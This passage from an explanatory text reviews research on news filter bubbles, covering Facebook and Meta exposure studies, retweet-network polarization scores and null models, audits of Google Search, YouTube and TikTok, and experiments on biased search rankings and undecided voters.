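The first two rows come directly from the paper, and the other two are approximated from its estimates of what each step removed. After ranking, a cross-cutting link from a friend was 8% less likely than a like-minded one to appear in a liberal's feed, and 5% less likely in a conservative's. For a liberal whose friends share 24 cross-cutting links for every 76 others, the 8% reduction is like cutting the 24 to about 22. Once a link was on the screen, liberals were 6% less likely to click it if it was cross-cutting, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

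The researchers concluded that individual choice limited exposure more than the algorithm did. If choice means clicking, this is true only of conservatives. Among liberals, ranking removed slightly more than clicking did. The biggest drop among liberals came from their friends, and people on Facebook mostly know their friends from school, family or work.

Other accounts of the study give different numbers. According to an editors' summary attached to the paper, ranking removes roughly 15% of cross-cutting content and clicks remove 70%, but neither figure matches any in the main text. Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring online social bubbles*, report a fall of more than 25% for conservatives and almost 50% for liberals. These figures agree with the table, but they measure the fall from the top row to the bottom row, most of which is due to friends and clicks. Nikolov and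 colleagues also point out that the random starting point may not exist in reality, since nobody gets news from a random sample of Facebook users.

### One outlet with two audiences

*Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* (2023), by González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, examined the same question with far more data. It was part of a collaboration between academics and Facebook's owner, Meta. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the study covered 208 million US adults and 640,000 political news links from 35,000 websites, from September 2020 to the start of February 2021. Each user had an estimated ideology score, so users did not have to state an affiliation. The researchers treated scores of 0.35 or less as liberal and 0.65 or more as conservative. A companion study used Facebook's internal machine-learning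 classifier to estimate political leaning.

For each link, González-Bailón and colleagues counted three audiences. The potential audience is everyone who could have seen the link, the exposed audience is everyone who saw it in their feed, and the engaged audience is everyone who clicked, reacted, commented or reshared. They summarised how far the two sides' audiences differed with an isolation index, which the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had used in 2011 to study news consumption. If *C*ᵢ conservatives and *L*ᵢ liberals see item *i*, and *C* and *L* are the totals over all items, then:

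isolation = Σ (*C*ᵢ/*C*) × *C*ᵢ/(*C*ᵢ + *L*ᵢ) − Σ (*L*ᵢ/*L*) × *C*ᵢ/(*C*ᵢ + *L*ᵢ)

The first sum is the conservative share of the audience for the average item a conservative sees, and the second is the same share for the average item a liberal sees. The index is 0 if both sides see the same things and 1 if they see nothing in common.

Iyer reports an index of about 0.35 for links that people saw, when the items are websites. For comparison, suppose there are only two outlets. Eighty of 100 conservatives and 20 of 100 liberals read one, and everybody else reads the other. The average conservative then reads an outlet whose audience is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% conservative. The figure for the average liberal is 32%, so the index is 0.36.

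The result depends heavily on what counts as an item. Suppose one newspaper publishes two articles, and 100 conservatives read the first while 100 liberals read the second. If the item is the outlet, both groups read something with a half-conservative audience, so the index is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the item is the article, conservatives read something with an all-conservative audience and liberals read something with an all-liberal one, so the index is 1 − 0 = 1. For the same set of visits, splitting outlets into articles can raise the index or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

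Some of the rise can be due to chance, because an article with a single reader always has a completely one-sided audience. If 1,000 articles had four readers each, and politics had no effect on who read what, the index would still average about 0.25. González-Bailón and colleagues avoided this problem by including only links that users had shared more than 100 times. The problem could be serious in a small sample of tracked browsers.

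Some outlets have articles that attract politically different audiences. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Curation Bubbles*, matched 1.6 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and scored articles by the likely party of the people who shared them, from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican). The Wall Street Journal averaged −0.34, close to the average for all political links in the data. Its ten articles with the most Republican audiences were largely conservative opinion pieces, while the ten with the most Democratic audiences were news reports that were good for Democrats or bad for Republicans. At the New York Times, by contrast, only 5% of articles had an audience clearly different from the paper's average. Outlet averages are least reliable near the middle of the scale, because an average there can come from articles with balanced audiences or from a mix of articles shared mostly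 by one party or the other.

Green and colleagues also had people judge which party 1,000 of the articles would appeal to. These judgements correlated at 0.75 with the articles' audience scores and at 0.55 with the outlets' scores. The sample exaggerates the advantage of article scores, since the researchers picked more articles whose audience was unusual for their outlet. Still, the judgements show that these unusual audiences were mostly responding to what the articles said.

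### Did ranking drive the audiences apart?

González-Bailón and colleagues reported that segregation was high and increased from the potential audience to the exposed audience, which suggests that ranking contributed. In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, a letter to *Science*, Messing (2023) objected that the increase appears only when segregation is measured by website. When it is measured by individual article, segregation is higher, but about the same before and after ranking. Messing had co-written the 2015 study and used to work at Facebook, but the objection rests on figures from González-Bailón and colleagues' own paper.

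An invented example shows how the index for websites can rise even though nobody's feed has narrowed. Conservatives see 100 links to Fox News and 100 to conservative videos on YouTube. Liberals see 100 links to the Huffington Post and 100 to liberal videos on YouTube. YouTube's audience as a whole is balanced, so the index for websites is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Now the algorithm demotes all YouTube links, perhaps because they load slowly, and each side sees only 50. The index for websites rises to 0.67, while the index for articles stays at 1. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, suggests that lower rankings for links to mixed sites such as YouTube, Reddit and Twitter could explain the discrepancy, though nobody has tested this.

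In their reply, González-Bailón and Lazer pointed out that the overall figure for articles combines changes in opposite directions. After ranking, segregation was higher for links posted by individual users and Pages (public profiles, such as those of newspapers or campaigns), and much lower for links posted in Groups. They also noted that articles' audiences became more lopsided by another measure, especially on the right. So the article-level data don't support a general increase in segregation after ranking, but they don't rule out an effect of ranking either.

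The high level of segregation is less controversial. It was greater for links from Pages and Groups than for links from friends, which makes sense if people choose Pages, but not friends and relatives, for their politics. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), far more links had an almost exclusively conservative audience than an almost exclusively liberal one. Of the political news links that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false, 97% were seen by more conservatives than liberals, though such links were a very small proportion of the total. The academics received the platform-wide data only in aggregated form, so these results describe the audiences of articles, not the range of news any one person saw.

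The two studies are too different to show a trend from 2014 to 2020. Bakshy and colleagues counted only links that friends had shared, among users who volunteered an affiliation, while the later team included Pages and Groups and nearly all users. The two teams also used different measures.

Even a clear increase from the potential to the exposed audience would not be the effect of the algorithm. In 2014, only 24% of the hard news that friends shared appeared on a user's screen, partly because people did not log in that day or stopped scrolling. Nobody could have read all of it, so a feed of everything available was not a realistic alternative. A chronological feed would also have left most of it out, and neither comparison shows what that feed would have kept.

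Facebook also helps determine which posts are available to a user before ranking, because it recommends friends, Pages and Groups, as Messing acknowledges in a longer article. Past rankings affect what friends read and therefore share. A user's past clicks also affect the ranking, so the user's habits contribute to the step that the researchers attribute to the software. These influences could make the measured step larger or smaller than the algorithm's true effect. To estimate that effect, researchers need to assign feeds at random, as another team in the 2020 project did.

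### Turning retweets into a polarization score

Retweets were easy to collect for years, and a common procedure uses them to calculate a single score for how divided a discussion is. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) describes the procedure in three steps.

The first step is to build the network. Its points are all the accounts that posted an original tweet with a given hashtag, or retweeted one. A tie joins two accounts if either has retweeted the other, and one retweet counts as much as fifty. Researchers usually keep only the largest connected part of the network, and two camps with no ties between them would then never appear in the same analysis.

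The next step is to find the two camps. Without using data on anyone's politics, METIS, the program that Salloum and colleagues mainly used, searches for a way to split the network into two large groups with as few ties as possible between them.

Finally, the researchers calculate how separate the groups are. One widely used score, Random Walk Controversy, starts at a random account and follows random ties until it reaches one of the best-connected accounts on either side, known as influencers. If *p*(AB) is the chance that a walk starting in group A ends at an influencer in group B, then:

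score = *p*(AA) × *p*(BB) − *p*(AB) × *p*(BA)

If 80% of walks end on the side where they began, the score is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60. If 50% do, the score is 0. A simpler score, the adaptive E-I index, compares the density of ties within groups with the density of ties between them. If 1% of the possible ties within each group exist, and 0.1% of the possible ties between groups, the index is (0.01 + 0.01 − 0.002) / (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.002) = 0.82.

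### How random networks score

Salloum and colleagues tested eight such scores on 203 Twitter networks, most of them from Finland's 2019 election. The average network had about 4,000 accounts with three ties each. They compared the scores with those of null models, randomised versions of a network that show what score would arise by chance. Their main null model, the configuration model, keeps each account's number of ties but rewires the ties at random. They then split each randomised network into two groups and scored it the same way as the original.

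All eight scores were often high for random networks. A network about a British election debate in 2015 (#leadersdebate) had a Random Walk Controversy of 0.57, but its randomised versions averaged 0.27. A Finnish network on transgender law (#translaw) scored 0.68, and its randomised versions averaged 0.74. Across the networks with fewer than four ties per account, randomised versions averaged about 0.45, so a score of 0.45 in such a network is not evidence of an echo chamber.

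The main reason is the way METIS finds camps. If a coin toss divided 4,000 accounts into two groups, about half the ties would cross between them. METIS instead looks for a division that very few ties cross, and there are so many possible divisions that in a sparse network it can nearly always find one, even if the ties are random. Very popular accounts add to the problem for scores based on random walks, because a walk that starts near such an account tends to end there.

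This could mislead a study of news algorithms. Suppose a new ranking makes everyone retweet more, in the same proportions as before. The network becomes denser, and the score may fall even though the two sides are still just as separate. Salloum and colleagues give a similar warning about an experiment that exposed people to opposing views and found that polarization increased. If the experimenters had measured polarization with Random Walk Controversy, the extra activity might have led them to the opposite conclusion.

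They correct for this by subtracting the average score of the randomised networks. #leadersdebate then scores 0.57 − 0.27 = 0.30 and #translaw −0.06, which reverses their order. In another version, they also divide the difference by the standard deviation of the randomised scores. This measures how surprising the difference is rather than how big it is, so a difference of 0.30 becomes 10 if the standard deviation is 0.03 and 30 if it is 0.01.

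Salloum and colleagues tested the correction by comparing the scores with labels based on reading tweets, which classed about 47% of the networks as polarized. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect match with the labels, the raw scores achieved between 0.20 and 0.53. Subtracting the random average improved these results by 38% to 220%, and every corrected score matched the labels better than the best raw one. After correction, the simple adaptive E-I index was among the best.

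The labels are a rough standard. A researcher labelled the 183 Finnish networks by looking for signs such as us-versus-them language, and any network with "election" in a hashtag automatically counted as polarized. The sample of tweets also included tweets from the leading accounts in each of the two groups the software had found, so the labels were not entirely independent of the network. But this seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement in all eight scores.

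### Later corrections and alternatives

Others soon adopted the correction. *How Many Tweets Do We Need?* (2022) applied it to political topics on Japanese Twitter, using a stricter null model that also preserves how much popular accounts connect to one another. *From chambers to echo chambers* (2022) instead measured how much the audiences of accounts in Twitter's climate debate overlap, and compared this with the overlap expected in a random network.

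Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, argue that subtracting a random score afterwards is unprincipled, because different null models give different baselines and it is unclear whether to keep the original groups or look for new ones in each randomised network. They also found a flaw in Random Walk Controversy itself. A walk that starts at an influencer has already arrived, so it always counts as staying on its own side. They acknowledge that this makes little difference with ten influencers among thousands of accounts, so it can't be the main reason for the high random scores in Salloum's networks.

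The paper's own measure, which doesn't use influencers, follows how information would spread from every account. It calculates how much of the information reaching each account comes from its own side and how much from the other. Once adjusted for group size, the average is zero for random networks.

This guarantee applies when the group labels are unrelated to the ties. METIS forms its groups from the ties, so a random network divided by METIS could still get a positive score. The new measure therefore solves the problem only if the groups are defined without using the ties, as with parties in the US Congress, where Preti and colleagues found that polarization has increased in recent years. For hashtag networks with no known groups, researchers still need to run the whole procedure, including the search for camps, on randomised networks.

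A null model can also preserve too much for a given question. *Polaris* (2024) introduces one that keeps both the number of ties each account has and the number of ties between the two sides. It is useful for testing whether some finer pattern goes beyond simple separation, but not for testing the separation itself, because every randomised version would have the same E-I index.

### Endorsement without exposure

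Even with these corrections, retweets are not a record of what people saw. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives all see the same 20 posts, half from each side, and almost always retweet posts from their own side, the isolation index for exposure is 0, but the retweet network has two clearly separate camps. People who read but never retweet are missing from the network unless they posted something themselves.

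People often mention or reply to opponents they would never retweet. *Multifaceted polarisation and information reliability in climate change discussions on social media* (2024) therefore calculates separate standardised scores for retweets and mentions. Mentions are better evidence than retweets that someone has encountered the other side, but neither captures what people read without responding.

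A high score, properly corrected, shows that people endorse posts from their own camp far more than chance would predict. They may see few other posts, or they may see a wide range and endorse mostly those from their own camp.

### Friends who think alike

Even if researchers had full records of exposure and found that people who follow each other share similar news, they could not conclude that one had influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after Joey because Joey's example inspired him. They might have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both like roller coasters, which appeal to the same thrill-seekers. Or the bridge might be collapsing,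 which gives both of them a reason to jump.

Homophily is especially hard to rule out when researchers have not measured the similarity that brings people together. In the earlier example of the maternity ward closure, suppose half of all users distrust the government, but the data don't identify them. In any week, a distrustful user has a 60% chance of sharing a story that blames the ministry, and a trusting user has a 20% chance. Each user follows one person who has the same level of trust as they do, and nobody influences anybody.

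If the person you follow shared such a story last week, there is a 75% chance that you are both distrustful. Your own chance of sharing one this week is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. If the person did not share one, the chance that you are both distrustful is one in three, and your chance of sharing is 33%. Nobody in this example influences anyone else, but people are 50% more likely to share a story after someone they follow has done so. This looks like influence, especially because the person they follow shared first.

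Accounting for your earlier posts would narrow the gap but not close it, because a week's posts reveal only part of your attitude. Shalizi and Thomas prove more generally that if an unmeasured trait affects both who connects with whom and what people do, observational data cannot separate influence from homophily without strong further assumptions. They discuss a careful study of how an online service spread among users of a messaging platform. The study matched people on 46 characteristics, but any other trait could still have produced part of the apparent influence.

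One-way ties can't by themselves establish influence, though it seems the natural explanation when Ian follows Joey, Joey doesn't follow Ian, and Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's. Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence. It can arise when the people whom others follow differ systematically from their followers.

Researchers can measure influence if they observe every trait that affects both people's ties and their behaviour, or at least enough to account for one of the two. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes this as generally impossible without a lot of control over data collection and very rich, expensive data on the traits behind people's ties.

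Shared surroundings, which on social media include the news algorithm, cause a similar problem. If the algorithm promotes the same story about the ward to two people who follow each other, both may share it without either having influenced the other. The algorithm may also have recommended that they follow each other because they had clicked on similar things. In a retweet network, both cases look the same as persuasion between friends.

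## Recommendation and user choice on Google Search and YouTube

The Facebook records could not show how much of the effect came from ranking and how much from users' own habits. On Google Search and YouTube, researchers have tried to separate the two by recording what real people saw and visited, running automated accounts that follow recommendations mechanically, and building an imitation of YouTube with randomised recommendations.

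### What Google showed and what people visited

For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) paid American volunteers to install a browser extension around the 2018 and 2020 elections. *Nature* published the final version in 2023. According to Northeastern University, where several of the researchers work, the study covers 102,114 pages of search results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 pages from 418 people in 2020.

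The researchers compared three records for each group. Exposure is the first page of results after each search, which the extension copied as it appeared. A "follow" is a visit to a site straight after a search. Overall engagement is every site visit in the person's browser history, however they got there.

Each news site had a partisan score from −1 to +1, based on how often registered Democrats and Republicans in a large Twitter panel shared it. Like the Facebook scores, this score describes a site's audience, not its slant. To score a page of results, the researchers took the running average of the site scores down the page, then averaged those averages. This gave the top links more weight, because people click them most and laboratory experiments suggest that the order of results can sway undecided voters. For example, if three results score 0.6, 0 and −0.3, the running averages are 0.6,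 0.3 and 0.1, so the page scores 0.33. With the same links in reverse order, it scores −0.12.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results on the page | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For scale, the Washington Post and the New York Times are 0.026 apart on this measure, and Fox News and Breitbart are 0.134 apart. So strong partisans on both sides saw a very similar mix of outlets on Google, but differed much more in what they read across the web.

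Much of the small gap in exposure came from who was searching and what they typed. People over 65 saw more right-leaning results than people under 25. In 2020, the difference in exposure between strong Republicans and independents was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the wording of the searches. Wording did not explain the difference in clicks, as strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning results than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats showed no such difference.

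The team also counted unreliable sites, defined as those that scored below 60 out of 100 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, or appeared on an earlier academic list. These sites appeared on 2.05% of the average participant's result pages in 2018 and 0.72% in 2020. Unreliable news made up 3.03% of overall engagement in 2018 and 1.86% in 2020. The exposure figures count pages and the engagement figures count visits, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than the partisan gaps do. In both years, about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of the engagement with unreliable news.

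Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' choices matter more than Google's ranking. The exposure result supports them, but "choice" is a generous name for everything in a browser history. It includes articles that people reached through Facebook or YouTube, where another algorithm had selected them first. The design also lacks the most direct test for a filter bubble, which is the same search by the same person with personalisation turned off. (Researchers later managed a comparison of this kind with two feeds for the same X user.)

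A small gap between the parties makes strong political personalisation unlikely, but it doesn't show that the results were varied. If Google sent everyone to the same five outlets, the gap would be zero. The Tow Center's *Personalization and Diversity in Algorithmic News Recommendations* (2018), a project announcement from Columbia University, reports that Google News came close to this in 2016, giving people of different political leanings very similar election news, mostly from a few mainstream national outlets.

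Search may also bring a more politically varied audience to the same outlet. In *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), researchers placed people on a political scale from 0 to 10 and calculated the variance among each outlet's visitors. It averaged 3.59 for visits through Google Search and 2.92 for visits that did not involve Google. However, people often search when they want something specific, so the ranking may not be what caused the difference.

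### Bots that start from a real viewer's history

On YouTube, a browsing record shows which videos people watched but not which ones the site offered them. Automated accounts, or "sock puppets", can record the offers. Researchers who used 100,000 of them in one audit argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. But a bot's record alone doesn't show what a real person with the same history would have watched. If a tenth of the videos a bot reaches by following recommendations are far-right, the person might have watched a larger or smaller share.

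*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024) supplied the missing comparison.

1. The researchers took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 sequences of 120 videos, 32 from mostly centrist viewers and 93 from viewers of far-right channels.
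2. For each sequence, four bots with cleared Google accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
4. The other three followed a rule for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random one of the first 30 in the sidebar, and the last took a random one of the first 15 on the homepage.
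5. The researchers scored every video by the politics of its channel and subtracted:

preference = score of the user's own path − score of the rule-following path

The scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and "far right" means above 0.16. If the control bot's videos average 0.20 and the sidebar bot's average 0.12, the difference is 0.08, or one standard deviation.

For centrist viewers, the bots that followed recommendations took nearly the same paths as the real person. For far-right viewers, these bots ended up with more moderate videos than the real person had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. When the bots always picked the top sidebar video, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so 30 of them added about 0.09. An extra experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

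The subtraction estimates what would happen if a viewer with a given history stopped choosing and followed a rule, not what would happen if YouTube removed its recommendations. The real person's path already included recommendations they had clicked, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes, so "preference" includes some of the algorithm's past influence.

Real viewers do not click at random. Suppose that 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that clicks at random would pick one of them 10% of the time, but a viewer who wants far-right videos could pick one every time. The sidebar would then be more moderate than the viewer's choices, even though it supplied every far-right video they watched.

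A bot can't get curious about a title, lose interest or change its mind. Bots used only on YouTube also lack the browsing history that people build up on other sites. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, point out that Google collects data through trackers on news websites, which could affect what YouTube recommends. They designed bots that visit news articles before YouTube, in browsers that allow or restrict tracking. Hosseinmardi's bots had only their YouTube histories. They also completed several months of viewing in two or three days by halving the time spent on each video and the pauses between videos. The researchers could not rule out that a slower experiment would give different results.

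In another experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist ones. A few were still on the homepage after 90, and they faded more slowly if the bot had first watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30. A viewer who wants to move away from far-right videos can evidently change the sidebar quite fast. Bots have no opinions, so the experiment could not test whether recommendations affect how much a viewer wants this.

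### An imitation of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site that looks like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments between 2021 and 2024. One experiment was about gun control and the other three were about the minimum wage. After exclusions, the first three experiments had 1,650, 1,679 and 2,715 participants.

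In those three, people answered questions about the policy and came back a week later to watch videos. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates got a liberal or conservative one at random. After each video, the site offered four more, drawn from YouTube's actual recommendations. For a random half of participants, three of the four shared the slant of the video they had just watched. The other half got two from each side. People watched up to five videos and could skip ahead after 30 seconds. They spent 23 minutes on average before answering the policy questions again.

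The slanted recommendations lowered the liberal share of the videos conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised it by 6 points among liberals. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the change mostly reflects which videos were recommended. Participants in every group also chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by clicking at random.

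Opinions moved much less. The researchers averaged the policy answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.02 to 0.04 on this scale, depending on the experiment. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero, but in the third experiment slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative on the minimum wage, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative. The second experiment, on the same issue, found neither effect.

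For conservatives in the gun control experiment, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.04. Adjacent answers to each question were 0.25 apart, so an effect of 0.04 would equal 16% of people moving one step on every question. The data therefore limit the average effect to a few hundredths of the scale, but don't show that it is zero. Moderates who got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative if their first video was conservative than if it was liberal, so the method could detect persuasion.

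The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme series had no detectable extra effect on opinions, although nearly 90% of participants said they had learned something.

These comparisons are all between one mix of videos and another, not between YouTube and a site without recommendations. The imitation site also did not tailor the videos it offered to anyone's long-term viewing history.

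### Is there no filter bubble, then?

Such results are evidence against a large political bubble for the typical American user of Google Search or YouTube in the years studied. People often cite them as proof that filter bubbles do not exist, but drawing that broader conclusion from them is risky.

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said this had cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023, and nobody can rerun the old system to check whether its early critics were right. Liu and colleagues partly address this problem by making the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones. Robertson's records end in 2020.

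All three studies are American, and a scale from Democrat to Republican doesn't transfer easily to countries with many parties. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) audited YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign, using bots that started with no history, opened the national news section and followed four videos through autoplay. This is a good way to find out what YouTube offers a new user, but it doesn't measure personalisation, so the audit can't show whether the American findings hold in France.

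Averages can also hide effects on small groups of heavy users. If 5% of Liu's participants had moved by 0.20 and nobody else had moved, the average effect would have been 0.01, too small for any of the experiments to detect reliably. Hosseinmardi and colleagues oversampled heavy viewers, which strengthens their study, but their heaviest far-right group still had only 17 histories.

The length of exposure is another concern. Liu and colleagues reply that 23 minutes is long for the field, since the median exposure in comparable experiments that *PNAS* published over a decade was 101 seconds. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects a quick effect, but it doesn't help much with the claim that years of recommendations gradually change people. Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news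 but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. However, that experiment tested a push towards balance, and a push the other way might work differently.

### Lopsided feeds on TikTok

TikTok users mostly watch whatever comes next, so the algorithm determines more of what they see than it does on YouTube. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, tested its "For You" feed in 323 bot runs over 27 weeks. The accounts appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Partisan accounts spent a day watching up to 400 Democratic or 400 Republican videos, then six days watching what TikTok recommended.

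*Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats. The imbalance appeared in all three states and remained after the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers.

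This is sound evidence that two similar treatments had unequal results, but the cause is less clear. The researchers acknowledge that the supply of partisan videos was uneven. If TikTok simply had more attacks on Democrats to offer, a ranking with no party bias could have produced some of the gap. The labels are also a weak point. The preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports that only 22.8% of the distinct videos had transcripts, and that three language models labelled those videos by majority vote. The team checked the labels against human ones and found that videos without transcripts had a similar partisan mix. The models may still share mistakes that a vote cannot remove, as with the French headlines.

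A feed can also lean toward one party without being narrow. The Democratic accounts saw more from the other side than the Republican accounts did, so it is hard to argue that they were in a tighter filter bubble.

Bot audits can miss personalisation if the feed never adapts to the bot. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched many partisan election videos, but their feeds showed no meaningful political personalisation. The researchers discovered this by checking the feeds, and they changed how they trained the accounts. Without this check, they might have reported that TikTok does not personalise political content.

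Audits of public view counts have a different weakness, which is that an unusually engaged audience can look like suppression. Ibrahim (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, found that such an audience explained an apparent "shadow ban", or hidden suppression, better than suppression did. For example, a video with 1,000 likes from 10,000 views can look suppressed next to one with 1,000 likes from 50,000 views, but its viewers may just be more likely to like what they watch.

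### Letting readers adjust the recommender

If choice matters so much, readers with more control over a recommender might use it to escape a filter bubble. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, recruiting 102 American crowdworkers in late 2021. Each participant spent about an hour voting 30 political articles up or down. Half also had sliders that showed which political stance and topics the system was favouring for them and let them change its recommendations.

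The researchers measured the extremeness and diversity of the top 200 articles in each person's ranking before and after the session. Every article had a stance from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Extremeness is the average distance of these stances from zero. Diversity is 1 if all five stances are equally common and 0 if only one appears. A list split equally between −2 and +2 articles has the highest possible extremeness, 2, and a diversity of 0.43. A list of only centrist articles scores 0 on both.

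Extremeness fell by 0.20 with the sliders and by 0.08 without them, but the difference between the groups was not significant. People whose lists were moderately or highly extreme at the start used the sliders to make them less extreme, while those with the least extreme lists made theirs slightly more so. The evidence is weak because each of these comparisons had about 17 people per group. None of the differences between the slider group and the control group passes the stricter threshold that the researchers calculated to allow for multiple tests.

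Diversity fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.17 with the sliders and 0.16 without. The researchers had sampled equal numbers of articles from the five stances, so a random ranking would have scored close to 1. Personalisation therefore narrowed the lists, creating a filter bubble in the sense defined earlier. The result came from a small experimental recommender whose formula gave higher scores to articles that matched the reader's politics, so we can't infer from it what Google or YouTube does. But it shows that personalisation can narrow a news feed within an hour, and that readers who move away from the extremes may accept a narrower range near the centre.

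## Biased search rankings shown to undecided voters

To find out how a biased page of search results would affect people's votes, researchers have to build such a page and show it to undecided voters, because records of what Google displayed to real users cannot show this effect. The psychologist Robert Epstein did this with Ronald Robertson, who later led the Google Search study described above. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India.

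### The mock search engine

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. The researchers recruited them through newspaper and online advertisements and notices in senior centres, and paid them $25. They used the 2010 Australian contest between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott so that nobody would have a settled view. Participants' familiarity with the candidates averaged 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

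Participants read short biographies, rated how much they liked and trusted each candidate, and said whom they would vote for if they had to choose that day. They then had up to 15 minutes to use Kadoodle, an imitation search engine with 30 results on five pages. The results linked to real web pages, and three independent raters had scored which candidate each web page favoured. Three randomly assigned groups got the same 30 results in different orders. One group saw the pro-Gillard web pages first and the pro-Abbott ones last, another saw the reverse, and the third saw an order that favoured neither candidate. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions again.

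In the first experiment, a quarter of the people in the two biased groups noticed the slant. To mask it in the second experiment, the researchers swapped the fourth result with one favouring the other candidate from near the bottom of the list. In the third experiment, they instead swapped the third result, which more people read than the fourth, and nobody showed any awareness of bias.

The fourth experiment repeated this last version with 2,100 Americans, who were paid a dollar each through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The fifth took place during India's 2014 national election, with 2,150 undecided, English-speaking voters who had not yet voted. Each saw search results that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral group. These voters knew the candidates well, with average familiarity between 7.7 and 8.5.

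### Vote manipulation power

Epstein and Robertson summarise each experiment with a measure of their own. If *x* people in the biased groups supported the candidate favoured by their ranking before the search, and *x*′ did so afterwards, then:

vote manipulation power = (*x*′ − *x*) / *x*

Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 support the candidate before the search and 65 do afterward. Vote manipulation power is 15/50 = 30%, but support has risen by 15 percentage points. If support had gone from 10 to 25, the rise would still be 15 points, but vote manipulation power would be 150%. The last column of this table gives the change in points, calculated from the published counts.

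| Experiment | Noticed the bias | Supporters before and after | Vote manipulation power | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, unmasked | 25% | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, light mask | 15% | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 0% | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| Mechanical Turk | 8.6% | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India | 0.5% | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

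The Mechanical Turk result is the most solid of the American ones. Gillard gained 24.6 points from the ranking that favoured her, and Abbott gained 12.6 from the ranking that favoured him. Gillard also gained 6.3 points in the neutral group, so the pages themselves seem to have helped her. Compared with that group, the two rankings had similar effects, shifting support by 18.3 points towards Gillard and 18.9 towards Abbott.

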